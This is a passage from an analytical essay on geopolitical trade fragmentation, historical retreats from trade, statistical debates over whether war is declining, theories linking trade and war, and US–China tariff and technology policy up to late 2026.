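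The best-known study is *Changing Global Linkages* (2024), by Gita Gopinath, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, Andrea Presbitero and Petia Topalova, all then at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They estimated that after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, trade between blocs fell by roughly 12% and foreign direct investment by roughly 20%, relative to flows within blocs.

The IMF result compares trade between blocs with trade within them. Suppose trade within blocs rises from 100 to 110 while trade between them falls from 100 to 97. Trade between blocs is now 12% lower than trade within them, though it has fallen by only 3% and total trade has grown from 200 to 207. A gravity model can therefore detect fragmentation while total trade grows, so the IMF result does not contradict Altman and Bastian's record index.

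The same four economists identified a group of "connector" countries that link rivals indirectly by trading with both sides. They also found companies moving production abroad to get around tariffs, according to Baldwin and Ruta in *The State of Globalisation*, a 2025 collection of research from an IMF conference. Two other contributors, Alen Mulabdic and Yoto Yotov, estimated that a spike in geopolitical tension cuts international trade by about 30%, the same effect as a worldwide tariff of up to 11%.

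### Realignment or rerouting

Richard Baldwin (2026) thinks the realignment in the 2025 figures is mostly an illusion. In *2025 Trade*, he breaks down world goods trade by seller and buyer for the five biggest traders and the rest of the world. Between 2024 and 2025, China's sales to the United States fell by 0.8% of world trade, while the rest of the world's sales to the United States rose by 0.6% and China's sales to the rest of the world rose by 0.5%. Other flows changed little. Baldwin concludes that Chinese exporters found another way to reach their American customers, and that economists are calling this "fragmentation" to avoid naming the countries responsible.

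Baldwin also objects to using UN votes to identify allies. A 2024 chart by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, based on the same ideal points, shows the United States at odds with Japan, Norway and Spain, and gives China only one ally, Egypt. It doesn't count France and Italy as allies, although they share a customs union. By this measure, the fall in US-China trade counts as fragmentation, but the trade that replaced it did not go to allies of either country. Baldwin regards the connector countries as an ad hoc addition that economists made to rescue the theory.

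This point has some merit, because General Assembly votes often concern matters with little bearing on trade, but the odd map does not produce the result. Altman and Bastian use the same kind of voting data and find that goods trade has shifted towards like-minded partners since 2016, and did so faster in 2023. When they exclude direct US-China trade and all trade involving Russia, they find no such shift after 2021. This supports Baldwin's claim that a few countries account for the change, but the sanctions on Russia are a real political break that Chinese rerouting does not explain.

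Baldwin's calculations use total trade, so they can't show that the goods leaving China are the ones arriving in America. In 2025 American companies were buying servers and chips for data centres from Taiwan, which Baldwin counts as part of the rest of the world. If China sold more cars to Brazil at the same time, the totals would look the same as if Chinese goods had been rerouted to America.

Four kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations. One is customs data for narrow product categories. If Vietnam starts to import more of a particular Chinese motor and to export more of the same motor to the United States, Chinese motors are being rerouted through Vietnam. Caroline Freund and four co-authors did a similar analysis for earlier years in the volume that Baldwin and Ruta edited. In official figures, China's share of American imports fell by 8 percentage points between 2017 and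 2023. After Freund and her co-authors allowed for goods passing through third countries and for small parcels that escaped duty, the fall was 6 points, so these two channels accounted for about a quarter of the official decline.

That leaves out Chinese parts in goods that really were assembled elsewhere. To count those, economists trace value added, using tables that record what each industry buys from every other, at home and abroad. The tables are Baldwin's best evidence, since China's share of the value in American imports had fallen only slightly by 2024, while its direct share fell from 22% to 14%. But the tables end in 2024. The direct share dropped to 9% in 2025 and 7% in early 2026, and nobody yet knows how much Chinese value arrived through other countries instead. The 2025 tables will do much to settle the dispute when they come out.

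Investment is a third clue, because a company can redirect a ship in a week but will not build a factory in a politically friendly country unless it expects the division to last. The evidence is mixed. Since about 2020, newly announced factories and offices have increasingly linked countries that vote differently, whereas mergers and acquisitions have moved towards friendly countries over the long run.

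After the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, the gap between American duties on Chinese goods and on those of other suppliers narrowed. Since April 2026, China's share of American imports has risen modestly, though the politics has not changed. Altman and Bastian tentatively suggest a link between the two. If they are right, the American importers behind the rise had been avoiding the tariffs and had no objection to China itself.

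For now, rerouting seems to be the better explanation for most of the change in US-China trade up to 2024, and a plausible but unproven one for 2025. This is only partly reassuring for the governments concerned, because dependence is much harder to see when it runs through two other countries.

### Early signs of regional trade in East Asia

In March Altman and Bastian thought companies had not responded to all this by producing closer to home, although many people had expected them to. According to DHL, traded goods travelled an average of 5,010 kilometres in 2025, the longest distance on record, and the share of trade within regions was at a new low.

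The October data qualify that. The March figure for average distance covered nine months and showed a small increase, but the full-year figure shows a small decline. Trade within regions then picked up in the first five months of 2026. East Asia and the Pacific accounted for most of the change, as the share of trade within the region rose from 57% to 60% and the average distance fell by 201 kilometres. In North America, the average distance rose by 140 kilometres because the United States traded less with Canada and more with Taiwan, Vietnam and South Korea.

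Altman (2026), in *Globalization Is Defying Expectations. Again*, calls these early signs. Five months is a short period, and AI may explain the trend, since factories across East Asia make server components and ship them to one another. New foreign investment has not shifted towards neighbouring countries in a comparable way. Even if the trend lasts, it will not amount to a political bloc, because the region includes both China and two of America's closest allies, Japan and South Korea.

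### What fragmentation would cost

In September the WTO published a model of the world economy in 2050 under three sets of rules. The figures below come from Xinhua's *WTO warns weakened trade rules could leave global GDP* (2026) and are differences from a baseline in which present trends continue. The assumptions come from 冯's *WTO报告推演三种未来情景* (2026).

| Scenario | What it assumes | World output | World exports |
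|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger common rules | WTO members open their markets further, agree rules for digital trade and services, admit more countries and make room for security concerns | +2.9% | +17.9% |
| Geopolitical blocs | Governments cooperate on trade mainly within rival blocs | −5.1% | −18.6% |
| Trade deals only | A network of free trade agreements replaces the common rules | −6.9% | −26.9% |

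Staiger put the gap between the best and worst cases at up to 10% of world output. Nordqvist (2026), in *WTO puts the cost of trade fragmentation at up to 10%*, treats the two losses as shortfalls from the best case, but they add up to Staiger's figure only if measured from the baseline. The loss in the blocs scenario is close to an earlier WTO estimate, reported in Trends MENA's *WTO says era of de-globalization is closer than it appears*, that splitting the world in two would cost about 5% of real income.

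Exports could still be higher in 2050 than they are today. If they grew by 2.5% a year in the baseline, they would rise by about 80%, and by nearly 50% in the blocs scenario. But their share of output would end up about 14% below the baseline with blocs and about 21% below it with trade deals only. Both scenarios would count as de-globalisation unless the share rises a good deal in the baseline.

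In the simulations, a world of free trade agreements does worse than a world of hostile blocs, probably because such agreements cover only 16% of goods trade today. Another 72% takes place on most-favoured-nation terms, under which a WTO member charges all other members the same tariff. If those terms disappeared, most trade would have no agreement to fall back on. This casts doubt on Baldwin's hope that regional deals can sustain the trading system without a leader. The deals may work well only while the common rules survive, and the share of trade on most-favoured-nation terms has already fallen from about 80%. The WTO has an obvious interest in showing that the world needs it, and Staiger himself stressed that these are simulations and not forecasts.

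The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) estimates that fragmentation under the trade and financial policies now in force costs $213–307 billion a year and adds 0.2–0.3 percentage points to world inflation. ANI's *Global economic fragmentation could slash USD 6.9 trillion from world GDP* reports a separate worst-case loss of $6.9 trillion, which assumes complete economic separation of East and West. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The WEF warns that global economic fragmentation is costing* (2026) gives this as 6.4% of world output, and the Forum expects countries outside the main blocs to lose 10.7%.

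Those two figures imply a world economy of about $108 trillion, so the present cost is between 0.2% and 0.3% of it, or $26–37 a year per person. The worst case would cost more than 20 times as much. At the present level, most voters and firms would hardly feel the damage, yet the expectation that barriers will come down as their costs rise depends on voters and firms feeling it.

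## What earlier retreats from trade and the record of war suggest

If the barriers now in force cost too little for most people to notice, something other than cost may have to bring them down. One earlier retreat in world trade was deep enough to suggest what that might be, and trade took six decades to recover from it.

### World trade from 1870 to 1974

*Reassessing the Evolution of World Trade, 1870-1949* (Klasing and Milionis, 2012) divides the combined exports and imports of about 50 countries by the value of what those countries produced.

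| Period | Exports plus imports as a share of output |
|---|---|
| 1870 | 18% |
| 1913 | 32% |
| 1939 | 11% |
| Late 1940s | 17.5–20.5% |
| 1950s and 1960s | 18.5–21.5% |
| 1974 | Back to about the 1913 level |

These percentages count each shipment as both an export and an import, so they are about double what they would be if only exports were counted. Earlier estimates showed a gentler rise and fall, from 14% to 23% and then down to 10%, because economists had valued trade at market exchange rates but output at common international prices. A haircut costs less in a poor country, so common prices make that country's output look bigger and its trade share smaller. Klasing and Milionis had to estimate output at market prices for most countries, and where they could check their estimates, the typical error was about a fifth. Some historians also put most of the first rise before 1870, but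 the collapse between the wars appears in every version.

Tariffs only partly caused the fall in trade between the wars. *The Rise and Fall of World Trade, 1870-1939* (Estevadeordal, Frantz and Taylor, 2002) found that trade grew before 1913 mainly because shipping became cheaper and more countries joined the gold standard, which fixed their currencies to gold and so to one another. By 1929 higher transport costs had reversed this growth, and in the 1930s the gold standard collapsed. Klasing and Milionis think studies of this kind understated the effect of tariffs because they used the wrong measure of output.

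The most notorious tariff of the period was the American Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930. Douglas Irwin, a historian of American trade policy, sees it as the product of a scramble among interest groups rather than of an ideology, according to The New York Sun's *Economic Nostalgia Proves a Flawed Guide*. Many countries retaliated, and Mitchener and Wandschneider found in *Trade Wars and Currency Wars* that American exports to them fell by as much as 33%. In *Two great trade collapses*, the economic historian Kevin O'Rourke judges that protectionism was much more severe in the 1930s than after 2008. British protectionism helped shift the country's trade towards the Empire, which he thinks had dangerous political consequences.

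Some of today's trade policies resemble those of the 1930s, but the circumstances and, so far, the results are different. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025) points out that Smoot-Hawley came eight months after the crash of 1929, whereas the 2025 tariffs began amid strong growth and low unemployment. Most governments stayed out of the 2025 tariff war. Trade fell by two-thirds relative to output between 1913 and 1939, whereas it is now only a little below its 2008 peak.

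Western Europe and Latin America accounted for most of the interwar collapse in trade, while Asian countries' trade kept growing relative to their output.

### What ended the retreat

Congress changed course only four years after Smoot-Hawley. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let the president cut American duties in return for cuts abroad, which gave exporters a reason to lobby for lower tariffs at home. Irwin treats the act as a turning point in *Clashing over Commerce* (2017), his history of American trade policy. Trade took another 40 years to regain its earlier share of output, so the effects of the tariffs and of the war that followed outlasted the policy itself.

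The Second World War left the United States with about half of the world's manufacturing, and most of its competitors in ruins or in debt. American officials then led the creation of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in 1944 and of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the WTO, in 1947. The American economy depended little on trade. From about 1840 to 1970, exports and imports each hovered around 5% of output, according to Conversable Economist's *US exports, imports and tariffs* (2026), which draws on Irwin's work. But as the Cold War set in, Washington wanted allies prosperous enough to resist the Soviet Union, and access to the American market helped them recover.

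Even with that sponsor, trade grew little faster than output for 25 years, averaging 19.5% of output. The date of 1974 may also make the recovery look faster than it was, because the price of oil had just quadrupled and inflated the value of trade.

The war and the American leadership have no obvious counterpart today. A war between nuclear powers might leave nobody to rebuild the trading system. The United States, which led the earlier recovery, is now leading the retreat. In *Trump's Trade War* (2025), the political scientist David Lake calls this a sharp break with the country's past. China is now the largest manufacturer, but it is poorly placed to take over. Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump went so deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. In his account, a stabilising country must,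 among other things, keep its market open to goods that other countries cannot sell elsewhere. China's large trade surplus adds to the supply of such goods.

Governments in the 1940s had to build common trade rules almost from nothing, and most world trade still follows those rules. A recovery in trade should therefore be easier to start now than it was then, provided enough large economies want one.

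The Princeton historian Harold James finds a more hopeful pattern in *Seven Crashes* (2023). Crises that begin with a shortage, such as the oil shocks of the 1970s, tend to increase globalisation, because buyers search more widely for what they lack and producers find ways to supply it. Crises that begin with a lack of demand, such as the financial crisis of 2008, tend to reduce it. If so, the shortages during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine should have encouraged trade, and trade did grow after both. But the tariffs of 2025 followed neither a slump nor a great shortage, so the pattern is of little use in predicting how long they will last.

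### The Cold War blocs

The Cold War is the second modern case. From about 1950 the United States and its allies restricted exports of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, whose members traded mostly with each other. World trade did not shrink relative to output, because most of the world's output was on the Western side, where trade barriers were falling. This is the closest precedent for fragmentation without de-globalisation. *Reports of the death of globalization are greatly exaggerated* (Altomonte, 2025) cites IMF economists who found the recent fall in trade between blocs modest compared with the Cold War. Today's connector countries had no equivalent then, because non-aligned economies were marginal to international production.

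The split lasted about 40 years in Eastern Europe, until the communist governments fell, but was much shorter with China. The United States embargoed trade with China in December 1950, during the Korean War, and President Nixon relaxed the embargo in 1971, while Mao Zedong was still in power. That decoupling was far more complete than the present one. By 1971 Washington and Beijing each wanted a partner against Moscow, and this did more to end the split than the cost of lost trade.

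Two or three cases show what is possible, but they prove very little about what is likely. The claim that a retreat from trade needs a great war to end it rests on the interwar retreat alone. If half of all such retreats ended peacefully, a historian who knew of only one would still have an even chance of finding that it ended in war. The cases are also not independent, since the war that helped to end the first retreat produced the blocs of the second.

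### The latest counts of armed conflict

There have been far more wars than retreats from trade, so wars ought to support firmer conclusions. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), in Sweden, counts a state-based conflict in any year when fighting over territory or government, with a government on at least one side, kills at least 25 people in battle. It calls the conflict a war if battle deaths reach 1,000 in a year. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946, and 13 wars, the most since 1992. Eight of the conflicts were between states, up from two in 2023 and also a record.

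Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people in 2025. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026), a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) report that uses the same data, puts battle deaths in state-based conflicts at about 153,000. The war between Russia and Ukraine caused at least 94,700 of them. A further 76,500 people died in one-sided violence, in which governments or armed groups kill civilians. That was more than five times the toll in 2024, largely because of massacres in Sudan. Fighting between groups with no government involved killed about 14,500, the fewest since 2013.

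Annual totals of conflict deaths vary widely. UCDP counted 76,300 deaths in 2019 (Pettersson, Davies and colleagues, *Organized violence 1989–2020, with a special emphasis on Syria*), 310,000 in 2022 and 154,000 in 2023 (Davies, Engström and colleagues, *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*). PRIO gives 188,000 for 2024.

Counts of conflict also depend on definitions. SIPRI's *Global trends in armed conflict*, which uses the Stockholm institute's own count, lists six conflicts between states in 2025, up from three, while the number of countries with fighting on their territory fell from 50 to 49. Both institutes agree that conflicts between states doubled in a year, but SIPRI's figures do not show violence spreading to more countries.

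### Whether the long peace was ever a trend

No two great powers have fought each other directly since the Korean War ended in 1953. Historians call the period since 1945 the "long peace", after a 1986 article by John Lewis Gaddis. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case that this peace is more than luck. He argues that a person's chance of dying by violence has fallen over many centuries, and credits stronger states, commerce, democracy and a growing revulsion at cruelty.

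Pinker measures war deaths relative to world population, and much of the dispute is about that choice. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) gives a middle estimate of 13 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, or 5.4% of everyone then alive, and 73 million for the Second World War, or 3.2%. By these estimates, the rebellion killed a larger share of the world's population, though the world war killed more than five times as many people. Cirillo and Taleb add that the rebellion's true toll could be a tenth of the usual estimate, which would make the world war worse on both measures.

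Both measures are useful, and the share of population killed shows the average person's risk, which is what Pinker wants to know. But Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who studies the statistics of war, objects that dividing by world population assumes that a larger population anywhere makes every war bigger. If Canada's population doubled, nobody would expect a war in Yemen to kill more people. Because world population has grown so much, dividing by it nearly always produces a decline.

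Cirillo and Taleb examined 565 conflicts over two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people. They found that a few enormous wars dominate the total, so the recorded average is a poor guide to the future. After allowing for wars worse than any so far, they estimated that the true average was at least one and a half times as high. Large wars over the past 500 years seem to have broken out at random, with no visible trend. Cirillo later wrote in *Forecasting* (2020) that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically.

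Wars on the scale of the two world wars have occurred once or twice a century. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, an interview about a 2013 paper, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller said another 70 to 75 years would have to pass without one before we could be confident that the underlying rate had changed. His later book, *Only the Dead* (2019), argues against the claim that war is in decline.

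A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer. If such wars arrive at random at a steady rate of two a century, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−0.02*t*). For the 81 years since 1945, that is about 20%, so going this long without one by luck would not be unusual. The chance falls below 5%, the usual threshold for ruling out luck, only after 150 years, in 2095. At a rate of one war a century, that would take 300 years.

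### Clauset's model, step by step

Counting only world wars leaves out most of the evidence. In 2018 Clauset published a model that uses every war between states, and *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) explains it in detail. The model revives Lewis Fry Richardson's theory that the timing and size of wars follow fixed statistical rules.

1. The data cover 95 wars between states that began in 1823–2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The largest is the Second World War, with 16.6 million.
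2. For timing, the model gives every year the same chance of a new war, regardless of what happened the year before. On average a war begins every 1.91 years. The real gaps between wars are consistent with this rule.
3. For size, the model uses a power law. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the probability of a war of size *x* is proportional to *x*^(−1.53), so the chance that a war exceeds a given size falls to about 30% when that size rises tenfold. Of 100 wars that pass 10,000 deaths, about 30 pass 100,000 and nine pass a million.
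4. Clauset calls a war large if it belongs to the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began in 1823–1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began in 1940–2003, or one every 12.8 years.
5. He then simulates many alternative histories. Each keeps the real starting dates and gives every war a size drawn at random from the real list, so the underlying danger never changes.

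Of these simulated histories, 62% had a stretch of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars. A peace like the one since 1945 is therefore normal at some point in two centuries, even if the risk of war stays constant. Even a run like the ten large wars that began between 1914 and 1939 appeared in 11% of the simulations.

Clauset gets a figure as high as 62% largely because he allows the quiet stretch to fall anywhere in the two centuries, whereas Pinker has reasons to expect a change after 1945 in particular. At the average rate for the whole record, 64 years would bring between eight and nine large wars, and by a rough calculation the chance of five or fewer in one chosen period is about 15%. That is much lower than 62%, but still too high to rule out luck.

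Clauset extended the simulations beyond 2003, with new wars starting at the old rate, to find out how long the peace would have to last to show that large wars had become less frequent. He compared them with a future in which large wars continue to start only once every 12.8 years. It takes about a century for 95% of the simulated histories to contain more large wars than that future. In Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he gives a range of 100 to 140 years. Even if no large war had started after 2003, the time needed would be only a few decades shorter. On the same assumptions, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War is 43% in any century.

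But the test would need another hundred years to detect a halving of the rate of large wars, so its failure to find a change is only slight evidence that nothing changed. Clauset accepts that the danger may have fallen, though not dramatically. He also says that a richer model that included who was fighting, where and why might detect a change sooner.

Other methods find a change. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, used an algorithm that splits the record of wars wherever their sizes seem to follow a new pattern, with a penalty for each extra split. It placed splits near 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, as well as in the 1830s and around 1994. An analysis discussed in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) allows for only one change and finds 1950 the most likely date, though 1939 and 1965 are also plausible.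 *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports no decline when war sizes are left unadjusted.

These researchers all study much the same small set of wars, so better statistical methods are unlikely to settle the question. A real fall in the risk of great-power war is plausible, because nuclear weapons would make such a war more destructive. The evidence for a fall has to come from explanations like this one, since counting wars is not enough to establish it.

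### The recent rise under the same test

If 60 or 80 quiet years may be due to chance, three violent years may be too. By Clauset's measure, the long peace has not ended. The war in Ukraine appears to be the only war between states begun in 2004–25 with more than 26,625 battle deaths. At the post-1945 rate, one or two such wars would have begun in those 22 years.

The jump to eight conflicts between states is harder to dismiss. If the long-run average were two a year, the number in 2023, and the conflicts were independent, a year with eight or more would occur about once in 900 years. But several were connected. PRIO lists Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, and a group of clashes arising from one regional conflict around Israel and Iran. If that group counts as a single dispute, the total is five, and a year with five or more would occur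 about once in 19 years. This crude calculation suggests that the rise may be real, but it doesn't show that the rise will last.

Small conflicts between states also matter because they may escalate into very large wars. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares each year's battle deaths with the previous year's in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. Fighting was about as likely to become ten times deadlier from one year to the next as ten times less deadly. Civil wars tended to become less deadly once they grew very large. The paper found no such tendency in wars between states, but it had data on only 18 of them. If this difference is real, eight conflicts between states carry more risk of a catastrophe than eight civil wars of the same size.

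### Trade as a restraint on war

The number of conflicts between states rose from two to eight while world trade was close to its record share of output, so a general loss of trade cannot have caused the increase. High trade did not prevent these conflicts either, just as it did not prevent the much larger war that began in Europe in 1914, a year after trade peaked.

The usual argument that trade prevents war is that trading countries have more to lose by fighting. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders care less about present trade than about the trade they expect. A country that relies on foreign supplies has good reason to keep the peace if it thinks those supplies will continue. If it expects a rival to cut them off, the same reliance makes it feel vulnerable, and it may fight before it grows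 weaker.

Suppose a country gains 10 a year from trading with a rival, looks 20 years ahead and expects a war to bring it a net 50. If it expects the trade to continue, peace is worth 200 and war makes no sense. If it expects an embargo in two years, peace is worth only 20 and war looks better, even though today's trade is the same.

Japan in 1941 is the clearest example. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which froze Japanese assets in July and in effect stopped the oil. Japanese commanders knew that their reserves would run down within a couple of years, and they attacked in December. But Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and the United States imposed the freeze in response to Japan's advance into southern Indochina, so the embargo was partly a result of Japanese aggression. Copeland replies by looking further back, to a Japan that saw foreign markets closing from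 1930. On that view, the turn towards empire that O'Rourke describes in British trade would be one of the causes of the war. Expectations are difficult to observe, though, and a historian who already knows that a country went to war can usually find someone in its government who was pessimistic about trade.

According to the theory, the total value of trade between the United States and China matters less than their controls on chips and rare earths, which give each government reason to expect trade to get worse. A truce that the two sides extend by two months at a time does little to improve those expectations.

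Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, found a different flaw in the usual argument. They treat war as a failure of bargaining between leaders who each know things the other doesn't. A leader is less likely to let a dispute escalate if war would interrupt valuable trade with the opponent. Trade with other countries makes escalation more likely, because it makes the opponent easier to replace as a trading partner.

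A country might gain 10 from trade with a neighbour, while its leader thinks a war would gain 5. If the country has no other trading partners, it would lose all 10 by going to war, so the leader holds back. If it could replace most of that trade elsewhere and would lose only 3, the leader would be tempted to fight. In this example, being more open to trade with the rest of the world makes the country more likely to attack its neighbour.

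Martin and his colleagues tested this on military conflicts between 1950 and 2000. Because war also disrupts trade, they used methods meant to isolate differences in trade that war did not cause. Direct trade between two countries lowered the risk of conflict, and openness to the rest of the world raised it. The effect of trade was surprisingly large between countries close to each other. An earlier version of their study suggests that this is why wars have become more local. VoxEU's *Make trade not war?* concludes that trade created by regional agreements makes war between states less likely, while greater overall openness makes it more likely.

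Their result may also help explain why the statistics of war look so steady over two centuries in which trade changed greatly, a question Clauset leaves open. If more trade both strengthened and weakened the peace, the two effects could have largely cancelled out. This is only a guess, because their data begin in 1950 and include few conflicts between great powers.

On this theory, the United States and China have moved in the wrong direction since 2016, because their direct trade has shrunk while each still trades a lot with other countries. Some of their trade with each other now passes through third countries, so a war would cost both more than it would appear from their customs records. But that extra loss can restrain only leaders who know about it.

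## Whether the policies would outlast the present leaders

Since the tariff war began in 2018, Xi has led China throughout, while the United States has twice changed both its president and the party in the White House. The American changes offer a small test of which policies depend on one leader.

### What survived two changes of president

| Measure | Introduced by | What the next president did |
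|---|---|---|
| Tariffs on Chinese goods, 2018–19 | Trump | Biden kept most of them and raised some in 2024, including the one on electric cars to 100% |
| Tariffs on steel and aluminium from allies, 2018 | Trump | Biden let in set quantities from the EU, Japan and Britain without the tariffs |
| Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines, October 2022 | Biden | Trump kept the system but allowed sales of some chips that Biden had blocked |
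| Worldwide caps on exports of AI chips, January 2025 | Biden | Trump withdrew them in May 2025 |

The measures aimed at China mostly lasted, but those that also affected allies did not. Mearsheimer, Altman and Bastian would all expect this pattern. However, two handovers of power are a small sample, and Trump reimposed the steel tariffs on allies in 2025.

The 2018 tariffs lasted partly because of the law behind them. Tariffs under Section 301 end after four years unless a firm or industry that benefits asks the government to continue them, which doesn't require a vote in Congress. Hundreds asked in 2022, so the tariffs stayed while Biden's officials reviewed them, and the review led to increases.

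In February 2026 the Supreme Court removed only the tariffs that Trump had based on emergency powers, leaving in place the 2018 tariffs and separate ones on steel and cars. Trump's stopgap 10% duty could last only 150 days without a vote in Congress, and the July tariffs over forced labour followed it. The administration planned another round, according to Main Street Independent's *Trump administration plans second tariff step over industrial subsidies* (2026). On 25 November USTR (2026), the American government's trade office, found that 14 economies were harming American commerce through excess industrial capacity, meaning their factories make more than the world will buy. It proposed duties of 20% on China and 15% on the EU, Japan and South Korea, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026).

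Importers would pay the higher of the new rate and the July rate, not both, according to CFi.CN's *美国拟对14国加征产能过剩关税 最高税率达20%* (2026). The duty on a Chinese product now taxed at 12.5% would therefore rise by only 7.5 percentage points, to 20%. The 2018 tariffs would still apply on top, as Inquisitr's *Trump administration proposes 20% duty on most Chinese imports* (2026) notes, and the total on some goods would pass 40%.

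If the new duties start in early 2027, they can run until early 2031 before any firm has to ask for an extension. By then, the next president will have been in office for two years. That president could end the duties sooner, but would have to confront the firms they protect. So the Court slowed Trump's tariffs down and may also have made them harder to remove.

### What a Democratic Congress can change

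In the midterm elections of 3 November, voters angry about living costs gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. Chu and Chan (2026) write in *Trump's political humbling signals short-term gain, long-term pain for China* that Trump's trade wars had pushed those costs up. People who expect the barriers to come down have been waiting for this kind of pushback.

Democrats in Congress may not achieve much. They may try to roll back some tariffs but are well short of the two-thirds of each house they would need to override a veto, as Xinhua's *How will midterm election results affect U.S. foreign policy?* (2026) explains. On election day Trump posted a picture of a red cap with the word "VETO" on it.

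Many Democrats do not oppose tariffs on China in principle. A commentator in iFeng's *国会易主，美国对华政策走向何方？* (2026) thinks they mainly dislike indiscriminate tariffs and would rather work with allies to restrict Chinese trade. Democrats can use hearings to question each exemption or concession Trump offers Beijing. The commentator therefore expects tariffs on China to stay high, but thinks further increases are less likely and a broad settlement will be harder to reach.

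Chinese analysts see some benefit in this. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University says in Hürriyet Daily News' *What the US midterms mean for ties with China* that Trump will be less able to bargain with tariffs. But they also expect the next president to be tougher. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Chu and Chan that two more years of stability would help China prepare for "a final showdown on Taiwan or maybe another trade war". Shen no longer speaks for the government, but if it reasoned as he does, it would welcome the thaw while continuing to prepare for it to end.

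### What Americans think of China

American opinion of China has softened since 2024. In January 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 8,512 adults whether they thought of China as a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States. In that survey, 28% chose "enemy", down from 42% in spring 2024, while 60% chose "competitor" and 10% "partner". In a second survey in March, 27% had a favourable opinion of China, nearly double the 14% of 2023 (Silver and Clancy, 2026).

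The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, asks Americans whether the United States should undertake friendly cooperation and engagement with China or actively work to limit the growth of its power. Support for cooperation rose from 40% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, and Kafura (2026), in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, reports that it reached 57% in July 2026.

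| Question | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| China is an enemy (Pew, January 2026) | 44% | 14% |
| Favourable view of China (Pew, March 2026) | 18% | 34% |
| Prefer cooperation (Chicago Council, July 2026) | 57% of those outside Trump's MAGA movement; most MAGA supporters prefer to limit China | 72% of liberals, 64% of moderates and conservatives |

The answers depend a good deal on the options offered. In 2024 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs included a third option, to cooperate when appropriate and limit China when appropriate, and 55% chose it, including majorities of both parties. Some of the 57% who now choose cooperation would probably choose this mixture if they could, and a president could cite support for it to defend almost any policy.

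Public opinion also changes too quickly to be a firm basis for policy. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China* reports that Generation Z's support for cooperation with China rose from 38% to 59% between 2024 and 2025. That shift could reverse just as quickly. In Pew's surveys, the share of all adults who called China an enemy fell from 35% to 25% within a few months in 2022, then climbed to its 2024 peak.

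The parties disagree sharply on tariffs. In a May 2026 poll reported by Michigan Public (2026), three-quarters of Republicans wanted higher tariffs on Chinese goods, while 83% of Democrats opposed an increase. A Republican who ran for president on lifting the tariffs would struggle in the primaries. A Democrat could propose this more easily, although voters who oppose an increase may not want a cut. Third Way, a centrist Democratic group, advised candidates that month to attack "chaotic tariffs" while promising to compete with China more effectively.

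### Technology limits during the thaw

Members of Congress from both parties have pressed for tighter limits on technology while the president has sought better relations. On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. Both committees' chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, belong to Trump's party. The Select Committee's *Investigation Details How Western Government Policy Enabled China's Rise in the Skies* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, criticised Western governments for helping China's aviation industry.

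Garbarino and Moolenaar found that American companies already use Chinese models widely, because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. Their examples include Airbnb and DoorDash, as Smalley (2026) describes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The two chairmen argue that China is deliberately spreading its models to make other countries dependent on it, and that ordinary tests may miss dangerous behaviour.

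Their main comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. A House committee warned about them in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to pay for its removal. The comparison holds only in part, because a downloaded model is easier to replace than an antenna on a mast, though a company that switches models must retest whatever it has built on top.

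The two chairmen will lose their posts in January, when Democrats take over the House. The pressure will probably continue, because limiting China's access to advanced chips is one of the few things the parties agree on. The iFeng commentator expects Congress to write into law controls that presidents have so far been free to adjust. One House bill that could do this is the MATCH Act, which would tighten restrictions on exports of chipmaking machines to China and push the Netherlands and Japan to do the same.

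Trump has used that freedom to loosen chip controls as well as tighten them. If Congress wrote the controls into law, a later president could not trade them away without another vote. Trump could veto a separate bill, but Congress often puts such measures into the annual defence bill, which is hard to block. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days. His veto may therefore protect the tariffs better than it protects his freedom to relax chip controls.

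### What China has planned

China's 15th five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, calls for much greater self-reliance in science and technology. The Communist Party's leaders adopted its main proposals in October 2025, a week before the Busan truce, and the legislature approved the full plan the following March. In the proposals, the leaders promised "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biological manufacturing.

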